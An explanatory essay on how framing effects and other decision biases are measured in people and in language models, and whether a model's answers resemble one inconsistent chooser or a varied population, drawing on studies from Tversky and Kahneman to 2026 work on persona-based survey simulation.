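# Whether a language model's decision biases resemble one person or a simulated population

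## How framing effects are measured in people and in language models

People often choose differently when the same options reach them in different words. Psychologists call this a framing effect, and since 2023 researchers have reported it in language models too. The best-known test is the disease problem, from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). The two psychologists asked university students to imagine that the United States is preparing for an unusual disease that will probably kill 600 people, and to pick one of two programs against it. One group of 152 students chose between these:

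- Program A: 200 people will be saved.
- Program B: a one-third chance that all 600 will be saved, and a two-thirds chance that nobody will.

A second group, of 155, got the same story with these:

- Program C: 400 people will die.
- Program D: a one-third chance that nobody will die, and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will.

A and C are the same program, because saving 200 out of 600 leaves 400 dead. B and D are the same gamble. Yet 72% of the first group chose the sure option and only 22% of the second group did. The framing effect is the difference between the two, 50 percentage points.

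Either preference is reasonable by itself, since the gamble also saves 200 people on average. Switching between them violates what decision theorists call description invariance, the rule that a preference between two options should not depend on how they are described. Tversky and Kahneman explained the switch with prospect theory, in which people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life counts for a little less than the one before. Suppose that the value of saving *x* lives is *x* to the power 0.88, an exponent they later estimated from people's choices, and ignore any distortion of the probabilities. Then saving 200 lives for certain is worth about 106 units and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth about 93, so the sure option is more attractive. When the outcomes are counted as deaths, 400 for certain weigh about 195 and a two-thirds chance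 of 600 weighs about 186, so the gamble seems less bad.

The effect has held up well, though it is usually smaller than in 1981. Kühberger (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, cites a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies close to the original, in which 63% took the sure gain and 41% the sure loss. This 22-point gap is less than half the original one, so anyone comparing a model with "the human effect" has to specify which human result they mean. Researchers also dispute whether the two wordings are equivalent. The sure option, "200 people will be saved", doesn't mention the other 400, while the gamble states both of its outcomes. Kühberger reports that the effect disappears when experimenters complete the sure option by adding "and 400 will not be saved".

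The 1981 experiment used a between-subjects design, in which each participant sees only one version of the problem and the effect is the difference between two groups. In a within-subjects design, each participant sees every version, so the experimenter can count how many switch. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, used both designs with Princeton undergraduates. In their first study, each student saw one version of the disease problem, and 28% chose the gamble when the options were described as lives saved, compared with 68% when they were described as deaths. In the second study, 292 students answered both versions about 50 minutes apart, with unrelated tasks in between and the programs renamed to make the repetition harder to notice. Their first answers showed the usual group difference, with 25% choosing the gamble in the lives-saved version and 57% in the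 deaths version. But 72% of the students picked the same program both times.

The two designs measure different things, and in a within-subjects design people can remember the first version when they answer the second. Students who scored high on a questionnaire about enjoying effortful thought were more consistent across the two versions than low scorers (79% against 65%), but the wording affected their first answers just as much as everyone else's. LeBoeuf and Shafir concluded that these students were good at avoiding inconsistency but not immune to the frame. A person who gives the same answer twice may have ignored the wording, or may have noticed the repetition and stuck to an answer that the first wording had produced.

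### How a language model answers

In the usual tests, a language model has no earlier answer to stay consistent with. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a special end marker, as *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes. If the instructions allow only "A" or "B" as a reply, the answer depends almost entirely on one draw. The model might give A a probability of 70% and B 30%, but the experimenter sees only one letter each time and can estimate the percentages by asking many times.

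A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. At any other positive temperature *T*, it raises the odds between two words to the power 1/*T*. Odds of 70 to 30 become roughly 60 to 40 at temperature 2, while at temperature 0.1 the more likely word comes up more than 99.9% of the time. At temperature 0, the software takes the most likely word.

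Sampling temperature can greatly change the size of a measured framing effect. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model chooses the sure option 55% of the time under one wording and 45% under the other, a framing effect of 10 points. At temperature 0.1, the same model chooses the sure option about 88% of the time under the first wording and 12% under the second, an effect of 76 points. The size of a model's framing effect therefore means little without the temperature, a setting that has no equivalent in human subjects.

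Experimenters cannot always control a model's temperature. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Setting the temperature to 0 also doesn't guarantee identical answers. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, points to rounding differences in the hardware, changes in the provider's infrastructure and unannounced model updates, and is most worried about the updates.

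A language model conditions each word on everything earlier in the session, so its answer to the "saved" version would influence a later answer to the "die" version. Researchers therefore open a new session for every question. In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) started a new ChatGPT conversation for each trial. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) also switched off memory and checked that no hidden instructions preceded the question. A run is one answer given in a new session with no memory of earlier answers.

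Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, wrote four scenarios similar to the disease problem (an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire). Each offered a sure option and a gamble, and was written in both a gain and a loss wording. They told each model that it was a participant in a decision-making study and had to reply with one letter. They shuffled which option came first, set the temperature to 1.0 and collected 30 runs for each wording of each scenario, or 120 runs per wording for each model. The framing effect is the percentage of sure choices under gain wording minus the percentage under loss wording, the same subtraction as in 1981. When given only the scenario, the six models showed effects of 27 to 79 percentage points.

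Framing effects are calculated the same way for language models as for people, but the study design combines features of the two used with people. Each run presents only one version of the problem, as in a between-subjects study, but both sets of runs come from the same model, as in a within-subjects study. Unlike a human participant who sees both versions, the model carries nothing over from one to the other, so it cannot notice the repetition and keep its answers consistent.

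The models tested also differ in how they were trained. A base model is trained only to predict text, so it continues the disease problem as it would any document, and its answer is whatever plausibly comes next. An instruction-tuned model is trained further to follow requests and behave as an assistant, and some models are trained further still in mathematical reasoning. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models and traced much of the difference in how they handle risky choices to training in mathematical reasoning. Assistant training can also interfere with a test. Suri and colleagues found that ChatGPT tended to avoid definite answers to questions about money, even hypothetical ones, so they moved their problems to other subjects and began their prompts by asking it to pretend to be an agent that can do anything.

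That opening resembles a persona prompt but is cruder. A persona prompt describes a person and tells the model to answer as that person. According to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, researchers usually give the model a description of a person or group (such as American women over 40), then a scenario, then the questions. Researchers who want a substitute for a survey write many such descriptions and collect the answers into a "silicon sample". In the experiments of *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), a software package for giving psychological tests to models, varying the persona had limited impact overall, while the results were sensitive to the wording and order of the prompt.

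### What varies on each side

Framing experiments on people and on language models both produce percentages, but the variation behind those percentages can come from quite different sources.

| What varies | In people | In models |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Person | Model, including its version |
| Role given in the prompt | Usually none | Persona |
| Repetition | Occasion: the same person asked again | Run: the same model asked again in a fresh session |
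| Question | Disease, money, storm | The same |
| Wording | "Saved" or "die", and paraphrases of each | The same |

The 1981 study asked one question on one occasion and varied the person and the wording. A typical model study uses one model and varies the run and the wording. A run is more like an occasion than a person, but the similarity is only rough. Between occasions, a person may sleep, change their mind or recall the question, whereas a model can be unchanged between runs and still give different answers because the software made another random draw.

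Lin objects to analysing each response from a model as though it came from a separate participant, a statistical error known as pseudoreplication. He compares this to a reading experiment in which one participant reads 40 sentences, which gives 40 observations but still only one participant. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) acknowledges that answers from fresh sessions may be independent draws once the model, prompt and settings are fixed. But unlike answers from different people, they all come from the same parameters and training. A thousand more runs would give a more precise estimate of how one model responds to one prompt, but no information about other models.

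The field's vocabulary makes it easy to confuse repeated runs of one model with a group of people. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports 60 "LLM-participants" per model in one of its datasets, but all 60 share the same parameters. Ge and colleagues use *p* both for the fraction of ten runs in which a model picks a given option and for the fraction of their 360 human subjects who pick it. They state that they treat the humans as a single population distribution, which is a sensible way to test whether a model's percentages track those of a group. But for a model, *p* is the chance that one system gives an answer, while for humans it is the share of people who gave it, and most of those surveyed may have had no doubt about their choice.

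Pooling answers can also hide how individual models behave. Wang and Zhang gave 82 models a voting dilemma in two wordings, with 20 runs each, and added up the answers within each model family, such as GPT or Llama. If a family's answers split evenly, each model's answers could vary from run to run, or the models could each answer consistently but disagree with one another.

Experimenters can separate some of these sources by design. Repeating a question in identical words shows how much answers vary from run to run, which gives a baseline for judging a change of wording. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) did this with seven models that gave advice in high-stakes situations. Two runs disagreed in about 7% of comparisons when the wording was the same and about 34% when the wordings were opposite, so random variation between runs can't explain most of the disagreement across wordings.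 Experimenters can also check their results by paraphrasing a question while keeping the same frame. Chandramouli and Gernand rewrote their original scenarios twice without changing the numbers or the gain or loss wording, and for one of their models the framing effect differed by 50 points between versions. With a single phrasing, they could have reported a much larger or smaller effect for that model without knowing that it depended on the phrasing.

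Some argue that a framing effect in a model does not show that the model lacks goals, since rewording also sways people and hardly anyone concludes that people have no goals. Anyone who makes this argument needs to specify which human case they are comparing the model to. The 72% and the 22% come from 307 students who each answered once, so the study did not show any individual student contradicting themselves. But when a model takes the sure option in most runs under one wording and rejects it in most runs under the other, a single system is making both choices. The closer human match might be one student who answers both versions, the same student on many occasions, or the whole classroom, and people are not equally consistent in those three cases.

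## What a group framing effect shows about the people in the group

Although each student in the 1981 experiment answered only one version of the disease problem, the group percentages limit how many would have switched. Suppose that each person has one answer they would give on first meeting the gain wording ("200 people will be saved") and one they would give on first meeting the loss wording ("400 people will die"). There are then four types of people:

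| Type | Answer to the gain wording | Answer to the loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Always sure | Sure option | Sure option |
| Always risky | Gamble | Gamble |
| Framed in the usual direction | Sure option | Gamble |
| Framed in reverse | Gamble | Sure option |

A between-subjects experiment records only one of the two answers each person would give, so it can't show anyone's type. A student who takes the sure option under the gain wording could be always sure or framed in the usual direction. But the group percentages limit the possible mix of types. The 72% who took the sure option under the gain wording are the always-sure people plus those framed in the usual direction. The 22% who took it under the loss wording are the always-sure people plus those framed in reverse. Subtracting 22% from 72% cancels out the always-sure people, so the share framed in the usual direction exceeds the share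 framed in reverse by 50 points.

Everyone framed in reverse takes the sure option under the loss wording, so that type can make up at most 22% of the group. It follows that between 50% and 72% of people are framed in the usual direction, and that between 50% and 94% would choose differently under the two wordings. The extreme cases look like this:

| | Fewest people framed | Most people framed |
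|---|---|---|
| Always sure | 22% | 0% |
| Always risky | 28% | 6% |
| Framed in the usual direction | 50% | 72% |
| Framed in reverse | 0% | 22% |
| Would choose differently under the two wordings | 50% | 94% |

Both columns reproduce the 1981 results exactly, but half the students have a settled preference in one column and hardly any do in the other. If people's answers to the two wordings were unrelated, about 62% would change their answer with the wording. Sampling error in groups of about 150 makes all these limits uncertain by about ten points.

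The minimum share of students who would switch answers is more informative than the maximum. A mixture of consistently cautious and consistently daring students can't produce a framing effect by itself, because each student would answer the same way under both wordings. If the two groups were alike, about half of the students or more must have been willing to choose differently under the other wording, although each saw only one.

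When the framing effect is smaller, the share of people who would choose differently under the two wordings is less certain. The 63% and 41% in the meta-analysis that Kühberger cites are consistent with any share from 22% to 96%. A larger sample doesn't narrow the range if each person still gives only one answer. Kühberger also cites a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries, with a framing effect about as large as the gap between 65% and 35%. At those percentages, the share could be anywhere from 30% to 100%.

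A group effect of zero also doesn't show whether framing affects individuals. Suppose half the people choose the sure option under the gain wording and the risky option under the loss wording, while the other half do the reverse. Then 50% choose the sure option under each wording, so the group effect is zero even though everyone's choice depends on the wording. The group effect is also zero if half the people always choose the sure option and half always choose the risky one.

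Some people do seem to shift in reverse, and one reason may be how they read the numbers. In *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making*, Mandel and Kapler (2018) describe an earlier experiment by Mandel. People who took the number in the sure option to mean "at least" showed the usual framing effect, and people who took it as exact did not. A minority who took it to mean "at most" showed a reversed effect. Each group's choices make sense given its reading. For example, at least 200 saved is better than exactly 200, and at least 400 dead is worse than exactly 400. So some of the people who change their choice may not be violating description invariance, because they understand the two wordings as describing different options.

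A person's type also depends on which two wordings the experimenter compares. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, a replication of an experiment by DeKay and Dou, reports that the effect among the original 1,427 participants ranged from reversed to amplified, depending on how the experimenters paired the gain and loss descriptions. DeKay and Dou also found an effect when they described both options completely, contrary to the earlier results in Kühberger's review.

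### Asking the same people twice

The obvious way to find out someone's type is to give them both versions. In LeBoeuf and Shafir's second study, 72% of the 292 students chose the same program both times, and three quarters of the other 28% shifted in the usual direction. Taken at face value, framing moved 21% of the students in the usual direction, 7% in reverse, and the rest not at all. LeBoeuf and Shafir note that earlier studies by Frisch and by Stanovich and West found similar proportions.

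The 32-point framing effect in the students' first answers (25% against 57% choosing the gamble) doesn't fit that reading. By the subtraction used above, at least 32% of the students would have answered differently if they had seen the other wording first. Only 28% contradicted themselves, so some students must have given a second answer that they would not have given if they had seen that wording first.

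The gap between 28% and 32% is small, and with about 146 students per wording the 32 could easily be off by ten points. But LeBoeuf and Shafir's figures give stronger evidence of the same thing. Over both answers, the net shift was 21% minus 7%, or 14 points. Because half the students met each wording first, this 14 is the average of the framing effects in the first and second answers. The effect was 32 points in the first answers, so it must have been about −4 in the second, which amounts to no framing effect. The second figure would have been around 32 if the students had answered the second version as if it were new, and −32 if they had all repeated their first choice. The result is roughly halfway between, so the second answers were strongly pulled towards the first.

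The same students answered a second problem, with its two versions about 25 minutes apart. They voted for one of two political candidates. Each candidate's policies were the same in both versions, but a different candidate represented the status quo. LeBoeuf and Shafir concede that this changes more than the description. Here 62% were consistent, and 57% of the others shifted in the expected direction. In the first answers, one candidate got 63% of the vote as the status quo and 47% otherwise, a difference of 16 points. The same calculation puts the effect in the second answers at about −5 points.

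LeBoeuf and Shafir explain such a pull by suggesting that people notice the repetition and avoid contradicting themselves. But the first wording may also set a point of view that persists after the wording changes, without the person noticing. Levin, Johnson and Davis (1987), in *How information frame influences risky decisions*, had people judge gambles under three differently worded conditions. They found a framing effect when they analysed only the first condition each person received, but no significant effect across all three. They concluded that the effect of the initial frame apparently persists through later changes.

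Either way, the 72% is a poor estimate of how many students were immune to the wording. The first answers imply that between 18% and 68% were.

A longer gap between the two wordings should weaken the first answer's influence on the second. *A New Look at Framing Effects* (Levin, Gaeth and colleagues, 2002) tested 102 people on both wordings, in sessions a week apart. It covered three kinds of framing: risky choice (as in the disease problem), attribute framing, which describes one quality of a thing positively or negatively, and goal framing, which stresses either the benefit of doing something or the harm of not doing it. The researchers subtracted each person's score under one wording from their score under the other. Risky-choice and attribute framing had reliable effects. From the distributions of individual scores, the researchers concluded that the group effects were representative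 of individuals, though some people showed no effect.

This is the best evidence here that the average effect is also a typical person's effect. It also fits LeBoeuf and Shafir's account of the pull. They note that people who enjoy effortful thought were no more consistent than others in the one-week study, and suggest that after a long enough gap even careful thinkers may not notice that the two problems are the same. Goal framing had no reliable group effect in that study, but as the zero case above shows, that result alone doesn't establish that the wording affected no one.

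### Asking the same people many times

Two answers per person are also too few to separate a framing effect from a slip or a change of mind. In Wyszynski and Diederich's laboratory experiment, reported in *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm* (2023), each student made 480 choices between a sure option and a gamble, with one or three seconds for each. The problems varied in the disease, the number of people affected and the chance of survival, and each had a gain and a loss version. Ninety-six of the choices had a clearly better option, and the researchers used these to exclude 12 of the 55 students for inattention.

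The remaining 43 students chose the gamble in 40% of the gain trials and 60% of the loss trials, but individuals varied widely around that 20-point effect. The number of times a student's choice changed with the wording ranged from 8 to 64, with a mean of 43, which Wyszynski and Diederich report as 67%. That percentage is hard to interpret because it implies 64 comparisons per student, while the 384 ordinary trials would make 192 pairs. The numbers of people affected came in nearly identical sets of three, such as 19, 20 and 21. If the researchers treated each set as one comparison, a single odd answer could have made it count as inconsistent. The inconsistency rate was 72% when students had one second to choose and 62% when they had three.

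Their online experiment, which is easier to interpret, gave 262 participants 32 pairs of matching gain and loss problems, with five seconds per choice. Participants changed their choice on 35% of the pairs on average, but some never did and at least one did on all 32. They chose the gamble in 34.5% of gain trials and 45.8% of loss trials, a group effect of only 11 percentage points. Applying the four-type arithmetic to pairs of choices instead of people shows that about 23% of pairs shifted in the usual direction and 12% in the opposite direction. Roughly a third of the changes therefore went against the group effect.

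Some of those reversals are probably noise, since anyone answering at random would change their choice on about half the pairs. The sample was also unusual, because most of the 1,327 people who accepted the task dropped out early or failed the attention checks. But the spread is hard to reconcile with everyone having roughly the same modest framing effect.

### Whether the same people shift each time

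If susceptibility to framing were a stable trait, people who shift on one problem should tend to shift on another. LeBoeuf and Shafir's results on two problems did not show this pattern. In their study, 28% of students were inconsistent on the disease problem and 38% on the election problem. If the two were independent, about 11% would be inconsistent on both, and 9% were. In Levin and colleagues' one-week study, people's scores on the three kinds of framing were not significantly related either.

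Zhen and Yu (2016), in *All framing effects are not created equal*, tested this directly with two tasks that researchers commonly use to measure a person's susceptibility to framing. One presents written stories like the disease problem. The other is a gambling task with real money, in which a participant might start with 50 yuan and choose between a gamble and a sure option described as "keep 20" or "lose 30". Zhen and Yu gave both tasks to 159 young adults and analysed data from 151. They also made gain and loss versions of each task, because the usual stories concern threatened losses and the usual gambling task concerns money just received.

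Both tasks produced clear group effects. People gambled about 10 percentage points more often under the negative wording in the stories and about 12 points more often in the money task. But the correlation between a person's framing effect in the usual kind of story and in the usual money task was 0.056, indistinguishable from zero. When Zhen and Yu combined the gain and loss versions of each task, the correlation rose to 0.167. This was statistically significant, but one score still accounted for less than 3% of the variation in the other. The two tasks would therefore give largely different lists of the people most open to framing.

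Zhen and Yu take this as evidence that the tasks may not measure the same thing. Measurement error could also explain the low correlation. Each person's score for the usual kind of story came from 16 choices, eight per wording, and a difference between two such small sets is bound to be noisy. Noise lowers a correlation even when the underlying traits are closely related. Zhen and Yu do not estimate how reliable their scores were. If the reliability of both combined scores were 0.3, on a scale where 1 means no measurement error, the observed 0.167 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.56.

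Researchers have had no more success finding a personality trait that identifies people susceptible to framing. In LeBoeuf and Shafir's first study, 365 students saw one wording of each problem. On average, 63% of a student's answers matched the choice predicted by the wording, compared with the 50% expected if wording had no influence. Each student's percentage correlated at 0.02 with their enjoyment of effortful thought. Mandel and Kapler tested several measures of thinking style on 190 students and 316 online workers, and none predicted who would choose in line with the frame. Wyszynski and Diederich found that people who scored high on two scales of risk-taking showed larger framing effects in the laboratory and smaller ones online.

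### Several biases in one person

Framing is one of many decision biases. Comparisons between people and models often involve a bias profile, which is the size and direction of each bias that a person, group or model shows across a set of tasks. If different people show different biases, few members of a group may have the group's profile.

Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper introducing prospect theory listed a number of biases, mostly as majority choices in pairs of problems. In *Are you an exception to your favorite decision theory?*, Regenwetter, Robinson and Wang argue that the people who show twelve biases together can't outnumber those who show any one of them. They illustrate this with the Linda problem, in which people rate a fictional woman as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

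The Allais paradox, for example, concerns two choices between lotteries. Anyone who maximises expected utility must either prefer A to B and C to D, or prefer B to A and D to C. In the 1979 data, 82% preferred B to A and 83% preferred C to D. Depending on how those majorities overlap, between 65% and 99% of people showed the paradox. Regenwetter and colleagues calculated such limits for 12 effects and concluded that at most 77% of people could have shown all of them, and that possibly nobody did.

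The 77% looks like a mistake. It comes from a pair of problems with majorities of 65% and 58%, for which the method used in the rest of the table gives a maximum of 93%. With that correction, the lowest maximum in the table is 85%. The claim that nobody may show all 12 effects still holds. Even if each effect is as common as the percentages allow, the shares of people who don't show each one add up to more than 100%, so it is possible that everyone lacks at least one.

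A possibility like this is not an estimate, and Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that Kahneman and Tversky reported that most individuals showed some of the effects, including the Allais paradox. A smaller example, the "fourfold pattern" in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version of the theory, gives a better idea of what is plausible. According to this pattern, people avoid risk when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely, and seek it when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely. If 88%, 80%, 78% and 87% of people respectively show the four parts, then between 33% and 78% show all four, or 48% if the parts are independent. At least one of the 1992 participants was a clear exception, taking the gamble in only 16% of the problems with an unlikely gain and in 80% of those with an unlikely loss.

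Averages of measured quantities can mislead in the same way. The 1992 paper reported a median loss-aversion parameter of 2.25, which is where the saying that losses loom about twice as large as gains comes from. Regenwetter and colleagues constructed seven imaginary people whose parameters have the same medians as in the 1992 paper. The seven people's loss-aversion values range from 0.001 to 9.95, and each person lacks at least one feature of the standard picture.

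In *Reply to Commentaries*, Regenwetter, Robinson and Wang answered three sets of critics. Scheibehenne argued that group-level statistics give more reliable predictions, and that a theory that accounts for every individual difference risks fitting noise. Regenwetter and colleagues compared this to predicting the roll of a die. The average is 3.5, which no roll produces, and the differences between the six faces are not noise. Erev and Feigin argued that methods that start from the distribution across a population do better in prediction contests than methods that start from each individual. Regenwetter and colleagues answered that a count of correct predictions can look excellent even when every person violates the theory somewhere. Both sides may be right, since a good forecast of a new group's average behavior needn't describe anyone in the group.

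Kellen's objection casts more doubt on the numbers. People sometimes press the wrong button or misread a question, and such errors move percentages towards 50%, so the true majorities may be larger than the observed ones. For another set of ten choice problems, Regenwetter and colleagues had calculated that at most 57% of people could fit a rival theory's predictions on all ten. Kellen showed that if everyone errs 30% of the time, this maximum rises to 68%. Regenwetter and colleagues accepted the calculation but called it one-sided, because an error rate of 70% would lower the maximum to about a third. Their reply is weak because it requires people to choose the option they don't want more often than the one they do. Still, Kellen's correction raises the maximum by 11 points, and the minimum possible share remains far below it.

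Researchers also disagree about what happens as the number of predictions grows. Heck argued in 2021 that worst-case limits of this sort were too pessimistic. Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2022), in *A re-examination of the lower bounds on the 'paradox' of converging evidence*, replied that his more favourable limits rest on untestable assumptions. They add that in both frameworks the share of people who fit every prediction shrinks quickly as predictions increase, even when the effects are large and the same people tend to show them.

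A group can be inconsistent in some ways even when every person in it is consistent. In another example from the reply, one person ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A, so the majority preference is circular even though each person's ranking is consistent. A framing effect is different because it requires that some individuals would change their choice under a different framing. A bias profile may contain both kinds of result, so each part of it should be checked separately.

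Readers usually take a group effect to describe most of the people in the group. In *Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions*, McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) showed 588 laypeople and 244 researchers a write-up of an experiment that included a typical claim about how "people" judged something, and asked what share of the participants the claim was meant to describe. Depending on the type of result, 81% to 88% of the laypeople and 73% to 80% of the researchers thought it meant a majority.

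McManus and colleagues then reanalysed the data behind ten publications and counted how many participants showed the whole pattern claimed in each. The shares ran from 3% to 50%. The lowest share was for the claim that people find it less acceptable to help a distant stranger the closer the helper is to the person neglected as a result. Only 3 of 97 participants in one experiment, and 30 of 397 in another, gave ratings that followed the full order.

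These figures don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers deliberately looked for cases of it. Their test was demanding because a participant had to match every part of a claim, and most claims had several parts. But it was also lenient, since any difference in the right direction counted, even a single point on a rating scale. McManus and colleagues also ran four experiments that ruled out several explanations based on noisy methods.

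One of the ten publications was the researchers' own earlier work on moral judgment. The pattern they had reported for the group fitted about 30% of participants, but it was the most common individual pattern, and the next most common fitted about 13%. The group's pattern is therefore the best single guess at how a new participant would answer, though it would be wrong about 70% of the time.

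## How one inconsistent chooser differs from a varied population

Suppose 60% of the answers to a yes-or-no question are "yes". The answers may come from one chooser who says yes 60% of the time, or from a population in which 60% of people always say yes and the rest always say no. If each answer comes from a separate person or a separate run, collecting more answers makes the 60% estimate more precise but can't distinguish between the two explanations.

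A second question helps distinguish an inconsistent chooser from a varied population if the same respondent answers both questions. For example, anyone with a settled view would give the same answer when asked whether a town should build a swimming pool and whether they would vote for a plan to build it. If everyone in the town has a settled view and 60% favor the pool, 60% say yes to both questions and 40% say no to both. If each person instead answers each question independently, with a 60% chance of yes, only 36% say yes to both (0.6 × 0.6) and 48% contradict themselves. Either way, 60% say yes to each question.

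Real groups usually fall between these extremes. In the middle row below, half the people in a town say yes 80% of the time and the other half say yes 40% of the time.

| Source of the answers | Yes to both | One yes, one no | No to both | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chooser who says yes 60% of the time | 36% | 48% | 16% | 0 |
| Half at 80%, half at 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.17 |
| 60% always yes, 40% always no | 60% | 0% | 40% | 1 |

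If each person answers at their own fixed rate, and nothing else links their two answers, the share who say yes to both questions equals the square of the average rate plus the variance of the rates across people. In the middle row this is 0.36 + 0.04. The excess over 36% therefore measures how much people's rates differ. The contrast grows with more questions. With ten such questions, the single chooser would say yes to all of them about 0.6% of the time, and the fixed types 60% of the time.

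The condition that nothing else links the answers matters because repeating an earlier choice makes a respondent look more like a fixed type than they are. Students in LeBoeuf and Shafir's study tended to do this when they saw the disease problem again.

### What a model carries from one question to the next

Suppose a researcher asks a model the first pool question in 100 runs and the second in another 100, then pairs the runs by number. Run 14 on the first question has no more in common with run 14 on the second than with run 83. As long as the model, prompt and settings stay the same, the paired answers will be uncorrelated apart from chance. Even a model whose probabilities matched the town's 60–40 split would answer yes to both questions in only about 36% of pairs. Any contradictions would come from the researcher's pairing, so they aren't evidence that the model is inconsistent.

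Within one conversation, by contrast, the first answer influences the second. A model can answer yes to the first question 60% of the time and, after a yes, nearly always answer yes to the second. Each conversation would then resemble one townsperson, and a hundred conversations would resemble a sample of the town, even though they all came from the same parameters.

Persona prompts also give separate runs something in common, since two runs can begin with the same description. But the description can only link the answers as far as it predicts them. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, measured how much of the link goes missing. They trained two small open-weight models on real answers to a European survey of personal values and an international survey of teachers. They then compared simulated and human answers using Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure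 of how closely answers to related questions go together. (In the pool example, alpha is 1 for the fixed types and 0 for the single chooser.)

One version of each model received a respondent's background and a single question at a time. Huang and colleagues tested one of the models on countries absent from its training data. The single-question version came close to the real share of people choosing each answer, but its alpha was off by an average of 0.49 on the values survey and 0.77 on the teacher survey. A version that received its own earlier answers reduced those errors to 0.09 and 0.08. It usually matched the shares for single questions less closely, so the researchers combined the two kinds of training to get both right. An assistant without this training may use its earlier answers much less, or too much.

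### The joint-answer test

Researchers can test whether a model resembles one inconsistent chooser or a varied population by asking it several questions in each of many conversations, then comparing the correlations between its answers with those among people who answered the same questions. If the model's correlations are near zero where the human ones are strong, the conversations look like repeated draws from one noisy chooser. If they resemble the human correlations, the conversations differ from one another in something like the way people do.

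The test can't work if the answers hardly vary. *Plausible but Not Valid*, a 2026 audit of 31 models, gave the models real people's details and had them answer a survey as those people, with 20 separate draws per person. On the statement "I don't like changes", rated from 1 to 5, one model answered 2 in 552 of its 560 draws. On that question, the model was a consistent chooser that answered almost the same way whichever person it was given, rather than an inconsistent chooser or a varied population.

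*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) separately measures whether the right pairs of questions are correlated and whether those correlations are as strong as in the human data. However, it correlates the average answers of demographic subgroups, and a correlation between group averages may not hold among the individuals in any group. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compares individual respondents instead, using a randomly chosen half of the human sample as its benchmark. Comparing two such halves with each other would show how much mismatch to expect from chance alone.

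A model's answers can also correlate for reasons that have little to do with a stable point of view. *From Prompts to Constructs* points out that a model's first reply makes consistent replies more likely later in the conversation. If a superficial feature of the prompt produced the first reply, the later consistency adds no evidence of an underlying disposition. Some models also tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, and researchers have found models endorsing both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". The questionnaire should include pairs of items that are unrelated or negatively related in people, because a model that merely repeats "yes" would produce positive correlations on those pairs too.

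Another check is to reverse the order of the questions. In *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, Wu and Xiao (2026) studied Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each answer option. They examined whether these probabilities could be used to build complete respondents, for example to estimate how many people have both credit-card debt and a car loan. A researcher can generate the debt answer first and use it to generate the loan answer, or start with the loan. If the model's probabilities all describe one population, both orders must produce the same mix of combinations. In both cases Wu and Xiao tested, the two orders produced different mixes.

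The size of such a disagreement sets a minimum on the error. Suppose 10% of the simulated respondents from one route would need different answers to match the other route. Then at least one of the two simulated populations must differ from the real one by 5% or more, whatever the real one looks like. People's answers can also depend on question order, but Wu and Xiao asked Jev to predict answers already on record, so the order of their questions should not have changed the predictions.

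Wu and Xiao also found a case where Jev got the overall share holding an opinion nearly right but its association with traditional values badly wrong. Jev estimated that 61% of the people surveyed would see men and women as similar in workplace abilities, and 63% did. Among men who said they had traditional values, Jev estimated 16%, but the survey figure was 56%. A simulated population built from Jev's estimates would greatly exaggerate the association between traditional values and this opinion, and a researcher who checked only the overall share would miss the error.

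### Variation within a person and between people

The joint-answer test requires human correlations for comparison, and these can come from two kinds of variation. Between-person variation is how different people's answers differ on one occasion, and within-person variation is how one person's answers differ from occasion to occasion. When both have the same statistical pattern, the process is ergodic, and a researcher can infer one kind of variation from the other.

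*Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* (Mistry, Branigan and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for this. Every individual must follow the same statistical model, and that model must not change over time. A town where everyone says yes to the pool 60% of the time, day after day, meets both conditions. The town of fixed types fails the first, because 60% of people say yes on any given day but nobody says yes 60% of the time.

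A correlation across people can even reverse within one person. Across people, faster typists make fewer errors, because practice improves both speed and accuracy. But when one typist speeds up, they make more errors. Mistry and colleagues studied brain scans of more than 4,000 young people doing a task that required them to stop an action, and found that some links between brain activity and behaviour had opposite signs across people and within them.

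In *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018) looked for such differences in six existing datasets with many measurements of each person over time. In the first, 78 people, 43 of whom had an anxiety or depressive disorder, rated their feelings from 0 to 100 four times a day for about a month. The researchers calculated each person's correlations across time, and also the correlations across people at each of 78 survey moments.

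Worry and depressed mood had an average correlation of 0.71 across people and 0.40 within them, with individuals ranging from −0.11 to 0.89. Fear and avoidance showed a similar gap, with correlations of 0.46 across people and 0.23 within them. In three of the other datasets, though, the correlation between positive and negative feelings differed by less than 0.1 between the two levels. Overall, Fisher and colleagues counted the average correlations as agreeing in four of nine comparisons.

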